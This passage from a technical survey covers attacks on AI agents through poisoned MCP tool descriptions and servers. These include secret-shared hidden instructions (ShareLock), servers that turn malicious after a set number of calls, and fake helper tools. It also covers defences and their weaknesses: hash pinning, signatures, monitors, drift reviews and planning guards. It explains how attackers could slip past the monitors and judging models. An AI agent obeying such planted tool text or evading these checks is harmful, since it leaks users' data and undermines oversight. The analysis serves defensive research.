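A joint check could look for encoded or random-looking text that nothing in the tool's description explains. One such passage might be an identifier or sample output, but similar passages of about the same length in five descriptions would be much harder to explain. ShareLock can't entirely avoid this pattern, because each share must be at least as long as the instruction it helps to hide.

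A limit on description length also makes shares harder to disguise. Splitting a 100-character instruction one character at a time gives each tool a share of 100 numbers. Disguising each number as an ordinary English word would make the share about 600 characters long, which exceeds the scanner's limit of 500. That limit flagged only 2.4% of the harmless descriptions, but it is less effective against short instructions.

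References between tools are another possible sign. Invariant Labs' shadowing demonstration depended on such a reference, but harmless tools refer to each other too. Six of the scanner's nine false alarms came from descriptions that named a sibling tool, for example to recommend it for text files.

A provider has much more reason to mention its own tools than to give instructions about another provider's. If the scanner had ignored references within one server, the six false alarms would have disappeared, leaving 3 in 125. However, this check would miss an attacker whose tools all come from one server. It also does little against ShareLock before the reconstruction trigger arrives, because the shares don't have to mention each other.

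A checker could also test whether each sentence helps an agent decide when to call the tool or how to fill in its arguments. For example, a paragraph on handling invoices would fail this test in a weather tool's description. The test works on single descriptions, but comparing them would show whether similar irrelevant passages appear in tools with quite different purposes.

How well these checks work against split instructions needs to be tested. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner judges each description separately, so its 44% can't be used to estimate this. Liu and colleagues' abstract doesn't specify whether any of the detectors they tried on ShareLock had all the descriptions at once. A useful test would run the same detector on the same attack twice, once with each description separately and once with all of them together. It would also include harmless sets of tools that often refer to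 each other, because without them a detector could score well by flagging every reference.

If the checker is a language model, it may follow the attacker's instruction instead of reporting it, because the attacker wrote the text to manipulate language models. A checker without access to tools or private data can at worst return a wrong verdict.

### Comparing the description with the code

When a tool's source code is available, a reviewer can check whether the description matches it. The code may do something the description leaves out, such as sending the arguments to a second address. The description may also contain text that corresponds to nothing in the code. Looking for such text might expose a share in ShareLock without anyone having to decode it, because the tool works just as well without it.

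A host could go further and discard the provider's description, then have a model write a new one from the code. Plain instructions and shares in the original text would then never reach the agent. But this also lets a provider target the writing model by putting instructions in the code's comments or function names. The approach also does nothing about malicious behaviour in the code unless the model recognises and mentions it.

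Programs that analyse code have not done well so far at detecting malicious tools. For *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours such as collecting passwords or deleting files. An automatic verifier rejected any tool that didn't carry out the intended behaviour or was too similar in structure to an earlier one. The researchers also inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from public platforms, and kept another 4,846 real tools as a harmless comparison.

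Hu and colleagues tried six detection systems on these sets. VirusTotal is a commercial malware service, and Bandit and Semgrep scan code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group, are designed to check agents' tools. The systems had high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Changing how much evidence a detector requires usually lowers one rate and raises the other, so high rates of both suggest that the systems are looking for the wrong evidence.

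The malicious tools were also cheap to make, averaging from 1.3 cents per working tool with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, 1,300 tools would cost about $17 to $43. An attacker can therefore afford a new program for every target, which makes each detected sample of little use to a scanner that identifies malware by its similarity to known samples.

None of the 13 behaviours involves waiting for a count, so these results don't measure how well the detectors would catch a tool with an activation threshold. A threshold should make a malicious tool harder to catch for any detector that runs it briefly and watches what it does, but it might help a detector that reads the code, because the counter and the comparison are extra evidence.

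But harmless programs also count calls, for instance to enforce a usage limit or to stop retrying after several failures. The scanner would have to determine what the program does with the count, which pattern searches do poorly. Kraishan checked samples of scanner findings by hand and found that 35 of 42 warnings about command injection (a flaw that lets input run as a command) were wrong, compared with 3 of 42 warnings about dependencies without a fixed version. One line of a file is enough to confirm a missing version number, whereas command injection depends on how the program later uses a value.

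Code analysis also requires access to the code, which Kraishan could obtain for only 66% of the servers in the registry, mostly because the others had no repository that was reachable during the census. For a remote server, even a complete repository is weak evidence of what the server does, because the operator may be running different code.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Pinning detects changes to a tool's definition without judging whether its description is malicious. When the user approves a tool, the host passes the definition through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value, and stores the result. Changing one character produces a different value, and with a modern hash function there is no known practical way to construct a second text with the same value. The host recomputes the value whenever the server supplies the tool list and raises an alert if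 it differs from the stored one.

This comparison detects any change to a tool's definition, however it is disguised. Adding a share, an encoded passage or a comma raises the same alert. The host also doesn't rely on the server to announce changes.

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined makes the comparison, although it would fit easily into how they work. All twelve configurations request the tool list at most once per session. The server that Fogel found in August changes its descriptions after three calls, but in these frameworks the new text can reach the model only in a later session, when the host requests the list again. Comparing the descriptions at the start of each session would therefore be enough to catch the change in these frameworks.

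*ETDI* adds digital signatures to pinning. The provider uses a private key to sign the complete tool definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool requires. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. Otherwise, it compares the definition with the one the user approved earlier. If the version number is higher, the client asks the user for approval again. If the content has changed but the version number has not, the client records tampering and also asks for approval again. The client's policy determines how it handles an older version.

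The signature protects users from impostors who offer a tool under a trusted provider's name. It also prevents an attacker who breaks into a server from changing the definition, unless they obtain the private key. It can't protect users from the provider, who can sign malicious tools.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested four malicious tools, all validly signed. The host stored the publisher's key and accepted only releases signed with it. Three of the tools leaked confidential data in all three trials. The fourth leaked nothing, but it had also sent nothing in the same set-up without a defence, so its result can't be credited to the signature check. Pinning the key ensures that releases come from the same publisher, but it doesn't restrict what the tool's definition contains. A fingerprint of the definition would not have helped either, because the hidden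 code was already there when the host accepted the tool.

The fingerprint also fails to detect a change in a remote server's code if the tool's description stays the same, because it is taken from the definition, which doesn't include the code. Zhou and colleagues' switching servers would evade it this way, as would the wallpaper tool in *ETDI*, which is still labelled version 1.0 after its provider makes it malicious.

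The proposed remedy is to add a hash of the tool's API contract to the tool's definition. The contract is a formal specification of the requests and replies that the underlying service accepts, and any change to it would then require a new version and renewed approval. However, a server can copy every request to an attacker without altering its contract. A dishonest provider could also change the contract and leave the old hash in place, because the provider supplies the signed hash. The measure is most useful against accidental changes by honest providers.

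An attacker can also put new code behind an old tool description by taking over an abandoned server. The Hacker News reports that OX Security's survey found expired domains among the public servers, and anyone who registers such a domain can answer the agent's calls. A signature on the definition would stop the new owner from changing it, but not from supplying the old signed definition and running a different program behind it.

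For a local server, the fingerprint can cover the program and all its dependencies as well as the definition. This exposes any new code, but not a call-count threshold that was already in the program when it was approved, because the same code runs on the first call and the fiftieth and only a stored number changes. Fingerprinting therefore can't replace a review of the code before the first approval.

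### How many alerts reviewers would get

Pinning is useful only if somebody reads the alerts, so it matters how often tools change. The best available evidence is indirect, because MCP's official registry keeps a history of each server's general description, software packages and remote addresses, but not of its tool definitions. Kraishan could therefore measure how often servers change their registry information, but not how often the fingerprints of their tools would change.

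The August 2026 census covers 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% had changed at least one recorded item, 36.4% had changed the general description, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the names stayed the same but the description or destination changed. "Silent" refers to what an installed client learns of the change, not to intent.

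Kraishan counted 16,627 changes across 37,160 updates in about eleven months, or 1.9 for each server with more than one version. An organisation using 50 such servers would have received about 93 alerts, or eight to nine a month, including two or three about the description.

The real number could be considerably higher. Many servers joined the registry partway through the period and had less time to change. Each server also offers several tools, and a change to any of them would alter a fingerprint. The census found an average of 16 definitions in each repository that had any. However, a few servers publish updates constantly, which raises the average above what a typical user would experience.

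Reviewing eight or nine alerts a month would take only about an hour and a half, at ten minutes each. Keeping reviewers attentive may be harder. If one flagged change in a thousand were malicious, an organisation with a hundred alerts a year would see one about every ten years, and by then its reviewers might be approving changes out of habit.

A change of host deserves more attention than most changes, because neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The census found 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine. The proposal is to ask for the user's consent again whenever the host changes. The census counted 441 such moves in eleven months. At that rate, an organisation using 50 servers with several versions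 would have had two or three requests over the period, few enough to investigate properly.

An organisation could also reduce the load by waiting a week before approving a new server. Among servers that changed, half first changed on the day they appeared, and three quarters did so within a week. Waiting would therefore avoid many early alerts, and the organisation would review a version that is more likely to last. However, waiting will not expose an attack with an activation threshold if nobody calls the tool during that week.

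Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. Most of those findings were for servers that accept connections without checking who is connecting. Frequent silent changes are therefore better evidence of careless maintenance than of an attack.

### Servers with no clean version

The value of comparing versions depends on how many malicious servers were once harmless. OX Security, which sells security products and so has an interest in the answer, published figures on this in 2026. It examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers and skills, between July and October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version observed, and 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls.

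It is unclear what these are percentages of. The 82% makes sense only as a share of the servers OX Security had flagged, since four in five of all MCP servers can hardly be malicious. The 67% could be a share of the flagged servers or of all the servers examined. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number of flagged servers, and nothing connects either percentage to the 15,465 servers in the company's marketplace survey.

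The first version OX Security observed may not be the first version released. If a server turned malicious in May and OX Security began watching it in July, it would count as malicious from the start. The true share with no clean version could therefore be lower than 82%. The sample also probably contains too few attacks with an activation threshold, because a server that behaves well for its first fifty calls is less likely to be flagged than one that attacks immediately.

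The same report found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, whereas Kraishan's census found no open poisoning in 14,353 servers. The results can both be right, because OX Security may have flagged only a small number of servers, and the affected ones might be remote servers whose code the census never obtained. Without the number of flagged servers, the percentage can't show how common poisoning is.

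If the 82% figure is even roughly right for attacks that scanners can recognise, most malicious servers would pass every later comparison with their first version. An organisation with limited time should then spend more of it on the first approval than on checking updates. But when a server runs on the publisher's own machines, the organisation can't verify which code is running, so it has to base its approval on the description and what is known about the publisher.

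## Watching behaviour across many calls

A fingerprint can't expose a call counter that was in a tool's code from the start. But the tool's behaviour changes at the threshold, and a host that records what each tool does can look for that change. The host needs a behavioural baseline, a record of how the tool behaved early on, when it presumably worked as described.

MCPShield, published by Zhou and colleagues in February 2026, relies partly on such a baseline. It makes trial calls before the agent uses a server, runs the real calls in a guarded environment, and periodically reviews the accumulated records.

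### From trial calls to periodic review

For the trial calls, a language model reads each tool's name, description and input schema and invents arguments, by default four sets per tool. No real user data is at risk. The model then reads each result and denies it if it contains malicious content or instructions, or doesn't fit the tool's description. The denial score of a server with n tools is the share of trial calls that the model denied:

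S = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

Here Mᵢ is the number of trial calls to tool i, and dᵢ is the number of those that the model denied. MCPShield rejects the server if S is above 0.5. A server with one malicious tool among five would score only 4/20, or 0.2, even if the model denied all four calls to that tool. MCPShield therefore also has the model judge the server as a whole, reading its descriptions and trial results together.

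If a server turns malicious only after the trial calls end, no judge can detect this from those calls, because until then the server returns exactly what a benign server would.

Once MCPShield has accepted a server, it runs each real call under a guard that limits which files and network addresses the server can use. A language model decides which internet domains the call needs. The guard blocks anything outside these limits and records what the server does, such as reading files, opening connections or starting other programs. A violation leads to immediate rejection, and a language model judges unclear cases. This stage can stop the call on which a server turns malicious, as long as the harm involves something the guard can observe.

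The periodic review uses the first five calls as its baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares recent behaviour with the baseline and gives a drift score from 1 to 5, with a limit of 4. Under its instructions, a change alone isn't malicious, and a high score requires behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

If the reviews follow calls 8, 11 and 14, a server that turns malicious on its sixth call makes three malicious calls before the first review. For switches from the sixth to the fourteenth call, an average of two malicious calls occur before the next review. A switch on the fifth call puts malicious behaviour into the baseline, and one on the fifteenth comes after the last review of a 15-call test. The reviews can therefore end an attack but usually can't prevent its first harmful call.

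Trial calls are more likely to expose an attack that uses a fragment threshold than one that uses a trigger. If a tool adds a fragment to every result, the model may detect the strange material long before all the fragments are present. It would find nothing if the tool waits for a trigger that the invented arguments don't contain.

MCPShield is weakest against a tool-count threshold because it assesses one server at a time. Its overall judgement might detect the shares of a hidden instruction if a single server supplied them all, but it never compares descriptions from different servers. The guard may not help either, since the harmful call could go to a trusted e-mail tool that behaves exactly as described. *ChainWatch* also objects that MCPShield and two similar defences were designed for single calls or single servers, and that their designers published no tests on multi-step chains.

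### Results by attack

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six models. It raised the overall defence rate from 10.05% to 95.30%. The overall rate weights six groups of attacks equally, although the groups range in size from 10 to 18 servers. The table gives all rates as percentages averaged over the six models.

| Attack group | Servers | Without MCPShield | With MCPShield | Lowest and highest model |
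|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSecBench (various attacks) | 12 | 2.8 | 95.4 | 85.5 to 100 |
| MCP-SafetyBench (various attacks) | 18 | 12.5 | 93.8 | 84.0 to 100 |
| DemonAgent (fragments) | 10 | 5.0 | 95.3 | 72.0 to 100 |
| Adaptive attack (text aimed at the judge) | 10 | 8.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MCP-Artifact (falsified results) | 10 | 31.7 | 97.5 | 90.0 to 100 |
| Servers that switch after 5 to 15 calls | 16 | 0 | 89.8 | 78.5 to 97.5 |

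MCPShield did worst against the switching servers, the only group with a call-count threshold. The next table shows which stage stopped them, along with the share of harmless servers that MCPShield wrongly refused. (For two models, the stages don't quite add up to the published total.)

| Model | Trial calls | Execution record | Periodic review | Total stopped | Harmless servers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
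| GPT-4o mini | 55.0 | 35.0 | 1.4 | 91.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6 | 54.2 | 26.7 | 95.5 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 58.3 | 17.9 | 78.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 17.5 | 97.5 | 18.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 22.4 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 83.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.8 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 92.2 | 29.4 |

The execution record stopped 47% of the switching servers on average, compared with 18% for the periodic review. But the review had fewer left to find. It caught about 64% of the servers that got past both earlier stages, ranging from 14% with GPT-4o mini to 88% with DeepSeek V3.2.

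The kind of harm probably also favoured the execution record. The published example switches to weather tools that secretly handle files and open outside connections, which the guard watches for. A tool that starts giving bad investment advice leaves no such trace, so the periodic review would have to detect it from the answers alone.

Against DemonAgent, MCPShield's defence rate was 72% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for the other five models. For those five, the trial calls accounted for the entire defence rate. DemonAgent's own auditor had detected nothing, but its instructions described the content as trustworthy, whereas MCPShield's judge looks for malicious content. The servers also returned encoded material in their results, so suspicious content was visible from the first call.

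The adaptive test used ten servers whose results contained short passages meant to sway the judging model. MCPShield stopped all ten with every model, but with GPT-4o mini the trial calls caught only 38%, and the execution record caught the rest. A guard that blocks forbidden connections doesn't depend on the judging model's opinion, which is a good reason to use both. With only ten servers tested, the true defence rate could be as low as about 74%. The published description also doesn't mention any server that adapted its timing to the baseline or the reviews, which is the most natural way for an attacker with a call-count threshold to adapt.

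### False refusals and costs

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MCPShield's results don't come from excessive refusal. This is fair for three of the models, but Qwen3 235B refused 29.4% of harmless servers. An organisation with 20 harmless servers would lose about six of them with Qwen3 and fewer than one with Gemini 3 Flash, which also stopped more of the switching servers. So the choice of judging model matters a great deal, although, judging from the percentages, the sample probably included only about 17 harmless servers.

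The trial calls use the most resources, but if they use at most 100 times as much as one normal interaction, they add no more than 10% over a thousand interactions. Analysing the execution record for the switching servers took 0.9 to 2.1 times as long as an ordinary interaction and used 40% to 82% as many tokens. Each periodic review took 35% to 92% as long as the server did without MCPShield and used 29% to 78% as many tokens.

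These drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that handles valuable data. False alarms may be a bigger problem over a long period, because each review is another chance to flag an honest server. Suppose each review wrongly flags an honest server 1% of the time, independently of earlier reviews. An honest server that receives 1,000 calls goes through 331 reviews, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³³¹, or about 96%.

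Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades as change-point detection. The aim is to detect a shift from a baseline quickly while limiting false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models. Requiring more evidence before an alarm reduces false alarms but gives a malicious server more calls before it is detected. The paper points out that drift can come from the requests, the model or the policy that governs its refusals. A company that replaces its model might therefore see every tool's record change at once, and would have to rebuild its baselines.

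### When the early calls aren't honest

A baseline learned from a tool is useful only if the tool's first calls were benign. The server that Fogel found in August changed its descriptions after a client's third call, so MCPShield's five-call baseline could already contain the malicious versions. MCPShield's trial calls, which come before the agent uses the server, might still have exposed the change. Four calls to each of the two tools would have passed the threshold, and MCPShield could then have seen the new descriptions by requesting the tool list again.

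A longer baseline describes normal behaviour better, but it also includes more malicious behaviour if the attack activates early. One remedy is to take the baseline from an independently reviewed version, but this isn't possible for a remote server whose code outsiders can't read.

The execution record is also unavailable for remote servers, because it has to be made on the machine where the tool runs. Zhou and colleagues designed MCPShield for self-hosted servers and left remote ones to future work. The periodic review can still compare a remote server's results and descriptions, but it lacks the stage that stopped most of the switching servers.

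No run went beyond 15 calls, so very high thresholds remain untested. A review every three calls would in principle still catch an attack with a threshold of 1,000 calls, but an organisation would have to keep the reviews running through hundreds of uneventful checks and compare recent behaviour with five calls made perhaps a year earlier.

### Judging the final call against the history

*Trust No Tool* (Yan et al., May 2026) considers whether the agent's next call is safe, given everything the tool has done so far, rather than whether the tool has changed.

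Their benchmark starts from 1,753 tasks in five existing test suites, almost half of them from RedTeamCUA, which tests agents that operate computers. The researchers made four variants of each task, 7,012 in total, and curated these down to 1,970 episodes. Every malicious case has a harmless counterpart with the same task and interface. Two auditors checked an initial set of 1,753 such pairs and agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7% of the time.

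The dormant tool activates when the final call includes every setting on one list, at least one on a second, and none on a third, which contains safety measures such as a review step.

The proposed defence, VISTA-Guard, summarises the three trial rounds as counts, for example of warnings or of results about the wrong object. It summarises the proposed call in a similar way, for example by how many of its settings switch off a check. A language model trained on labelled episodes reads both summaries and assigns log-probabilities to two answers, "low risk" and "high risk". The risk score is

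r = e^(s_high) / (e^(s_low) + e^(s_high))

and VISTA-Guard refuses the call if r reaches a limit set on the training data.

Yan and colleagues measure success by G = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R), where A is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and R is the percentage of harmless calls refused. A defence that accepts every call or refuses every call scores zero.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted (%) | Harmless calls refused (%) | Score G |
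|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 5.0 | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3 8B | 7.6 | 11.6 | 67.6 |
| VISTA-Guard with Meta CWM 32B | 5.2 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Word-frequency classifier, same input | 9.1 | 17.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 without special training | 22.2 | 80.4 | 0 |
| ToolShield, a rule-based defence | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the benchmark explains much of this. After training, even the word-frequency classifier, a simple statistical method, beat both GPT-5.4 and the largest VISTA-Guard model. GPT-5.4 had no examples of what to flag, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how well a stronger model would do with the same training.

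The call history mainly helped Llama 3.1 8B to identify harmless calls. Given only the final call's settings, the model accepted 4.5% of malicious calls but refused 89.0% of harmless ones. Adding the history cut refusals of harmless calls to 18.8% and left the share of malicious calls accepted almost unchanged at 4.6%.

It is less clear what the model learned from the history. In the paper's main example, a document tool returns two warnings during the trial rounds, and VISTA-Guard then refuses a risky export. Yet the published formula for the history's risk score subtracts 0.30 for each warning, because warnings in the training data indicated a benign tool with ordinary faults. That formula gives the example a history score of zero, the safest possible value, so the refusal must be based on something else in the input. A real attacker controls the tool's warnings, so they are poor evidence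 that the tool is benign.

The Mistral version was also tested on 9,216 episodes from two other benchmarks, with kinds of tool it hadn't seen before. It accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but refused 25.5% of harmless ones, which few users would tolerate.

More observation helped, even though the dormant mode doesn't depend on a count. In a separate test on 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 stopped 56% of malicious calls and refused 29% of harmless ones after three trial rounds. The published scores imply that after six rounds it stopped 89% and refused 27%.

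VISTA-Guard would probably do poorly against a call-count threshold, because a server that turns malicious on its fiftieth call can do so during an ordinary weather request, with a clean history and nothing suspicious in the settings.

### Newer detectors for two of the thresholds

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tests the call-count threshold more directly. Its servers return honest results before call N and altered ones from call N onward. The nine kinds of alteration include empty results, reversed meanings and genuine data about the wrong company. A defence called SHIELD compares each response with baselines learned during the honest phase. It needs no access to the server's machine, so it could also monitor remote servers.

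SHIELD reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, so it stopped only about 39% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. MCPShield's results look far better, but it had access to execution records, and the published example of its switching servers does things that such records expose. False data in the right format is much harder to recognise. SHIELD's result is probably the better guide to what a host can expect when it sees only a server's responses. Rostamzadeh and colleagues leave to future work both attacks from several servers and attackers who adapt to the baseline period.

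Asking a tool the same questions again makes false data easier to spot. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a bank of test inputs and the tool's answers to them when the host first accepts the tool. Later, the host secretly picks some of these inputs, sends them again and compares the answers. If a changed tool answers 5% of inputs differently, a random sample of 64 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those inputs. In a test with an agent, this check reduced the number of tasks affected by replaced tools from 15 of 16 to 9. Two replaced tools always passed because they differed only on inputs outside the bank.

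Chen and colleagues also queried 59 tools from 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven gave different answers although their versions were pinned, so a host would have had to investigate about one tool in eight. ProbeID can't detect a tool that steals data while its answers stay the same. A call-count threshold can also contaminate the first recording. If a server switches on its fiftieth call and the bank takes 64 calls to record, the last 15 answers in the trusted reference are malicious. Later checks also help by raising the server's call count with test data.

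Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a detector for an attack with a fragment threshold. Four poisoned tools each add one encrypted fragment to their results, and a program outside the agents assembles the payload after the run if all four fragments are present. The detector, a classifier that reads the run so far, flagged 99.5% of 428 successful attacks, typically with twelve steps left in the run. An attack like SkillTrojan, which assembles its payload during the run, would leave less time to respond.

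The classifier raised false alarms on 1.1% of runs without fragments and on 27.6% of all runs labelled safe. The second rate is higher because the safe runs include 553 that contained fragments which never became a working payload. Judging from the two percentages, the classifier flagged about 80% of those 553 runs. Most defenders would want those alerts, which makes the higher rate less of a concern.

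Detection depended mostly on how the fragments looked. When the researchers rewrote them as ordinary English words and held false alarms near 1%, the whole-run classifier's detection rate fell to 65%, and to 44% if it couldn't use the length of the results. A simpler detector that saw only the latest result caught 78% with length and 30% without it. Watching the whole run therefore helped only when neither the fragments' appearance nor the results' length could be used to detect the attack.

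The classifier also had trouble with unfamiliar tools. A version trained on weather, news and geography tools had an F1 score of zero on database tools, which means it caught none of the attacks. It still tended to rate attacked runs as more suspicious than safe ones, but its alarm limit was wrong for these tools, so each organisation would have to set the limit using its own data.

None of these studies tests an instruction split by secret sharing, and no other published runtime detector appears to have been tested on ShareLock. AlignmentCheck, one of the detectors that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines, could plausibly detect it. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the original request and a record of the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest step serves an aim the user never had. This check doesn't depend on how the instruction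 reached the agent. It could detect the attack only after ShareLock had activated, and it would have to run before each call to prevent the harm.

The same paper lists rare attacks among the things standard evaluations hide. In Fernandez Arias and colleagues' data, about one run in five was a successful attack. If only one run in 10,000 were a successful attack, a detector with their classifier's 99.5% detection rate and 1.1% false-alarm rate would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught.

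## Limiting what tools can do together

A host can also limit the damage without recognising the attack. If the e-mail tool can write only to colleagues, an agent can't mail a stolen file to an outsider, whatever led it to try. The rule applies to every call, so it doesn't matter when a poisoned tool reaches its activation threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* expresses a successful theft of data as five conditions that must all hold:

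S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

An attack can steal a secret only if all five of these conditions hold: the agent has access to the secret (S), a trigger activates the attack (T), the agent has the authority to act (A), a route out is open (E), and the attacker can receive and read the result (R). An activation threshold makes T hard for a tester to produce, but the host can restrict S, A and E without knowing anything about T.

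### How one tool borrows another's access

A poisoned tool with no access of its own can use the shared context to steer the agent into using a tool that has access, as Invariant Labs' adding tool did with an e-mail tool. In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues measured how many real tools an attacker could exploit in a similar way.

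Their malicious tools are disguised as helpers for genuine ones. For example, one genuine tool finds news about a company but needs its stock symbol rather than its name. If a malicious tool is described as a way to look up symbols, the agent tends to call it first, even when the model could supply the symbol itself. The malicious tool can then collect data by requesting it as an argument, or corrupt the genuine tool's results by returning false information. In one run, an agent looking up Netflix's share price received the symbol for Nike. A malicious tool can also run after the genuine one and alter its output.

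Li and colleagues automated the attack in a program called Chord. It writes a malicious helper for each target tool, gives a GPT-4o agent tasks that need the target, and checks whether the agent calls the helper. If so, Chord tests whether the helper can harvest data from the target and pollute it. The researchers collected 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks and tested the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate environments. Chord got the agent to call a helper alongside 50 of the 66 tools, harvested data from 48 and polluted 45.

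A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds, with the helper placed either before or after the target. This standard is lenient, but it has little effect on the first number, because the median success rate among the 50 tools was 100% when the helper ran first. Polluting was less reliable and failed in most rounds against about half of the vulnerable tools. The study assumes that the user has already installed the malicious helper, so it doesn't estimate how many agents are under attack.

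Four existing defences made little difference in a test on ten tools. The agent called the helper in 57% to 79% of attempts with a defence in place, compared with 73% to 78% without one. Most of these defences look for content that doesn't belong in the task, which a plausible helper doesn't contain.

Two systems designed to isolate tools also failed. IsolateGPT separates the tools while they run, but its planner still reads their descriptions. In all ten runs, it scheduled a malicious fare calculator directly after a genuine ride-hailing tool. ACE plans the task before it looks at the available tools, then finds the closest match for each step. It chose a malicious tool whose description matched the planned step better than the genuine tool's did. Isolating the programs therefore isn't enough if a malicious description can still influence the plan.

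### Tool-Guard

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose Tool-Guard, a defence that acts on the agent's planning. It keeps a main list, which starts with every tool, and a list of "influenced" tools, which starts empty. The planner proposes a next call from each list separately, and Tool-Guard picks one of the proposals.

Before the call runs, a language model checks whether the tool is relevant to the user's task and the steps so far. It then checks whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results, so a bank account number found in neither would fail. If either check fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the influenced list and plans again.

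Suppose a poisoned weather tool's description instructs the agent to e-mail account details to a stranger. The agent proposes the e-mail, the second check rejects it, and the e-mail tool moves to the other list. The agent can still send e-mail, but it now plans its e-mails without the weather tool's description. Tool-Guard doesn't need to identify the poisoned description, but it must detect that the proposed call is wrong.

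Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, after poisoning about 40% of the tools. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Tool-Guard | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | Tasks completed without an attack, Tool-Guard | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Tool-Guard |
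|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 0 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 2.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0 | 1.0 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 1.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1 | 1.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 67.0 |

With Tool-Guard, at most two of 97 attacks succeeded against any model. Task completion also changed, but most of the differences could be chance. When Shi and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test five times, completion without an attack had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

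In a stress test on GPT-4o mini, the four most important and frequently used tools were poisoned, and a poisoned imitation of the tool the attack was trying to misuse was added. This raised the attack success rate without a defence from 10.3% to 19.6%, while Tool-Guard kept it in the low single digits.

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, found that Tool-Guard's checks stop the attacks, while moving rejected tools to a second list helps the agent finish its work afterwards. With the checks alone, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 2.1% of the time, the same as with the full system, but the agent completed only 26.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% for the full system. Hiding rejected tools from the planner, instead of moving them to a second list, gave a completion rate of 41.2%.

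The protection therefore depends on how well the checking model performs. The model had trouble when the user's request resembled the attacker's aim, such as a request to summarise a posted article and send it to a colleague. Shi and colleagues' published instructions for the relevance check also include the description of the tool under review, so if that tool is poisoned, the attacker's text reaches the checker. This contradicts their claim that poisoned descriptions never reach the checks.

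Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. An average banking task went from 4 seconds to 15, and a travel task from 12 to 40. This overhead seems reasonable for an agent that can move money, but users may not accept it for simple lookups.

### Whether separation would keep shares apart

ShareLock works only if at least t shares of its hidden instruction are in the same context. Nobody appears to have tested Tool-Guard against ShareLock, so the following is an inference from the two designs.

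All the shares start on Tool-Guard's main list, so they are together when the agent plans its first step. If the reconstructed instruction leads to a suspicious e-mail, Tool-Guard moves the e-mail tool but leaves the shares on the main list. It could block the harmful call, but it wouldn't stop the model from reconstructing the instruction.

The published planning prompt weakens the separation further. In the paper's description of the method, the planner sees one list at a time, but the prompt in the appendix includes both lists and an instruction to choose from only one. With that prompt, the e-mail tool and all the shares stay in the same context even after the move.

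A host could instead divide its tools into g groups from the beginning and show the planner one group at a time. For every group to stay below the threshold, the number of shares n has to satisfy

n ≤ g(t − 1)

because with more shares than that, at least one group must contain t of them. Two groups can never separate the shares of a (3, 5) attack, since 5 is more than 2 × 2. Three groups can, but if each share is equally likely to land in any group, three or more still end up together 63% of the time.

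Grouping tools by server would be more reliable than dividing them at random. Shares from five different servers would never reach the same planner. If one server supplied all the shares, its instruction could still be reconstructed, but that group's planner could not use another server's e-mail tool. Shi and colleagues describe a version of Tool-Guard that separates whole servers, although it too starts with all of them together.

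Strict separation makes tasks that need several tools harder. An agent that has to find a free afternoon, check the forecast and invite a colleague needs three servers, so something has to carry results from one group to the next. An attacker could put instructions in those results, so the host would need rules about what may pass between groups.

### Giving each tool only the access it needs

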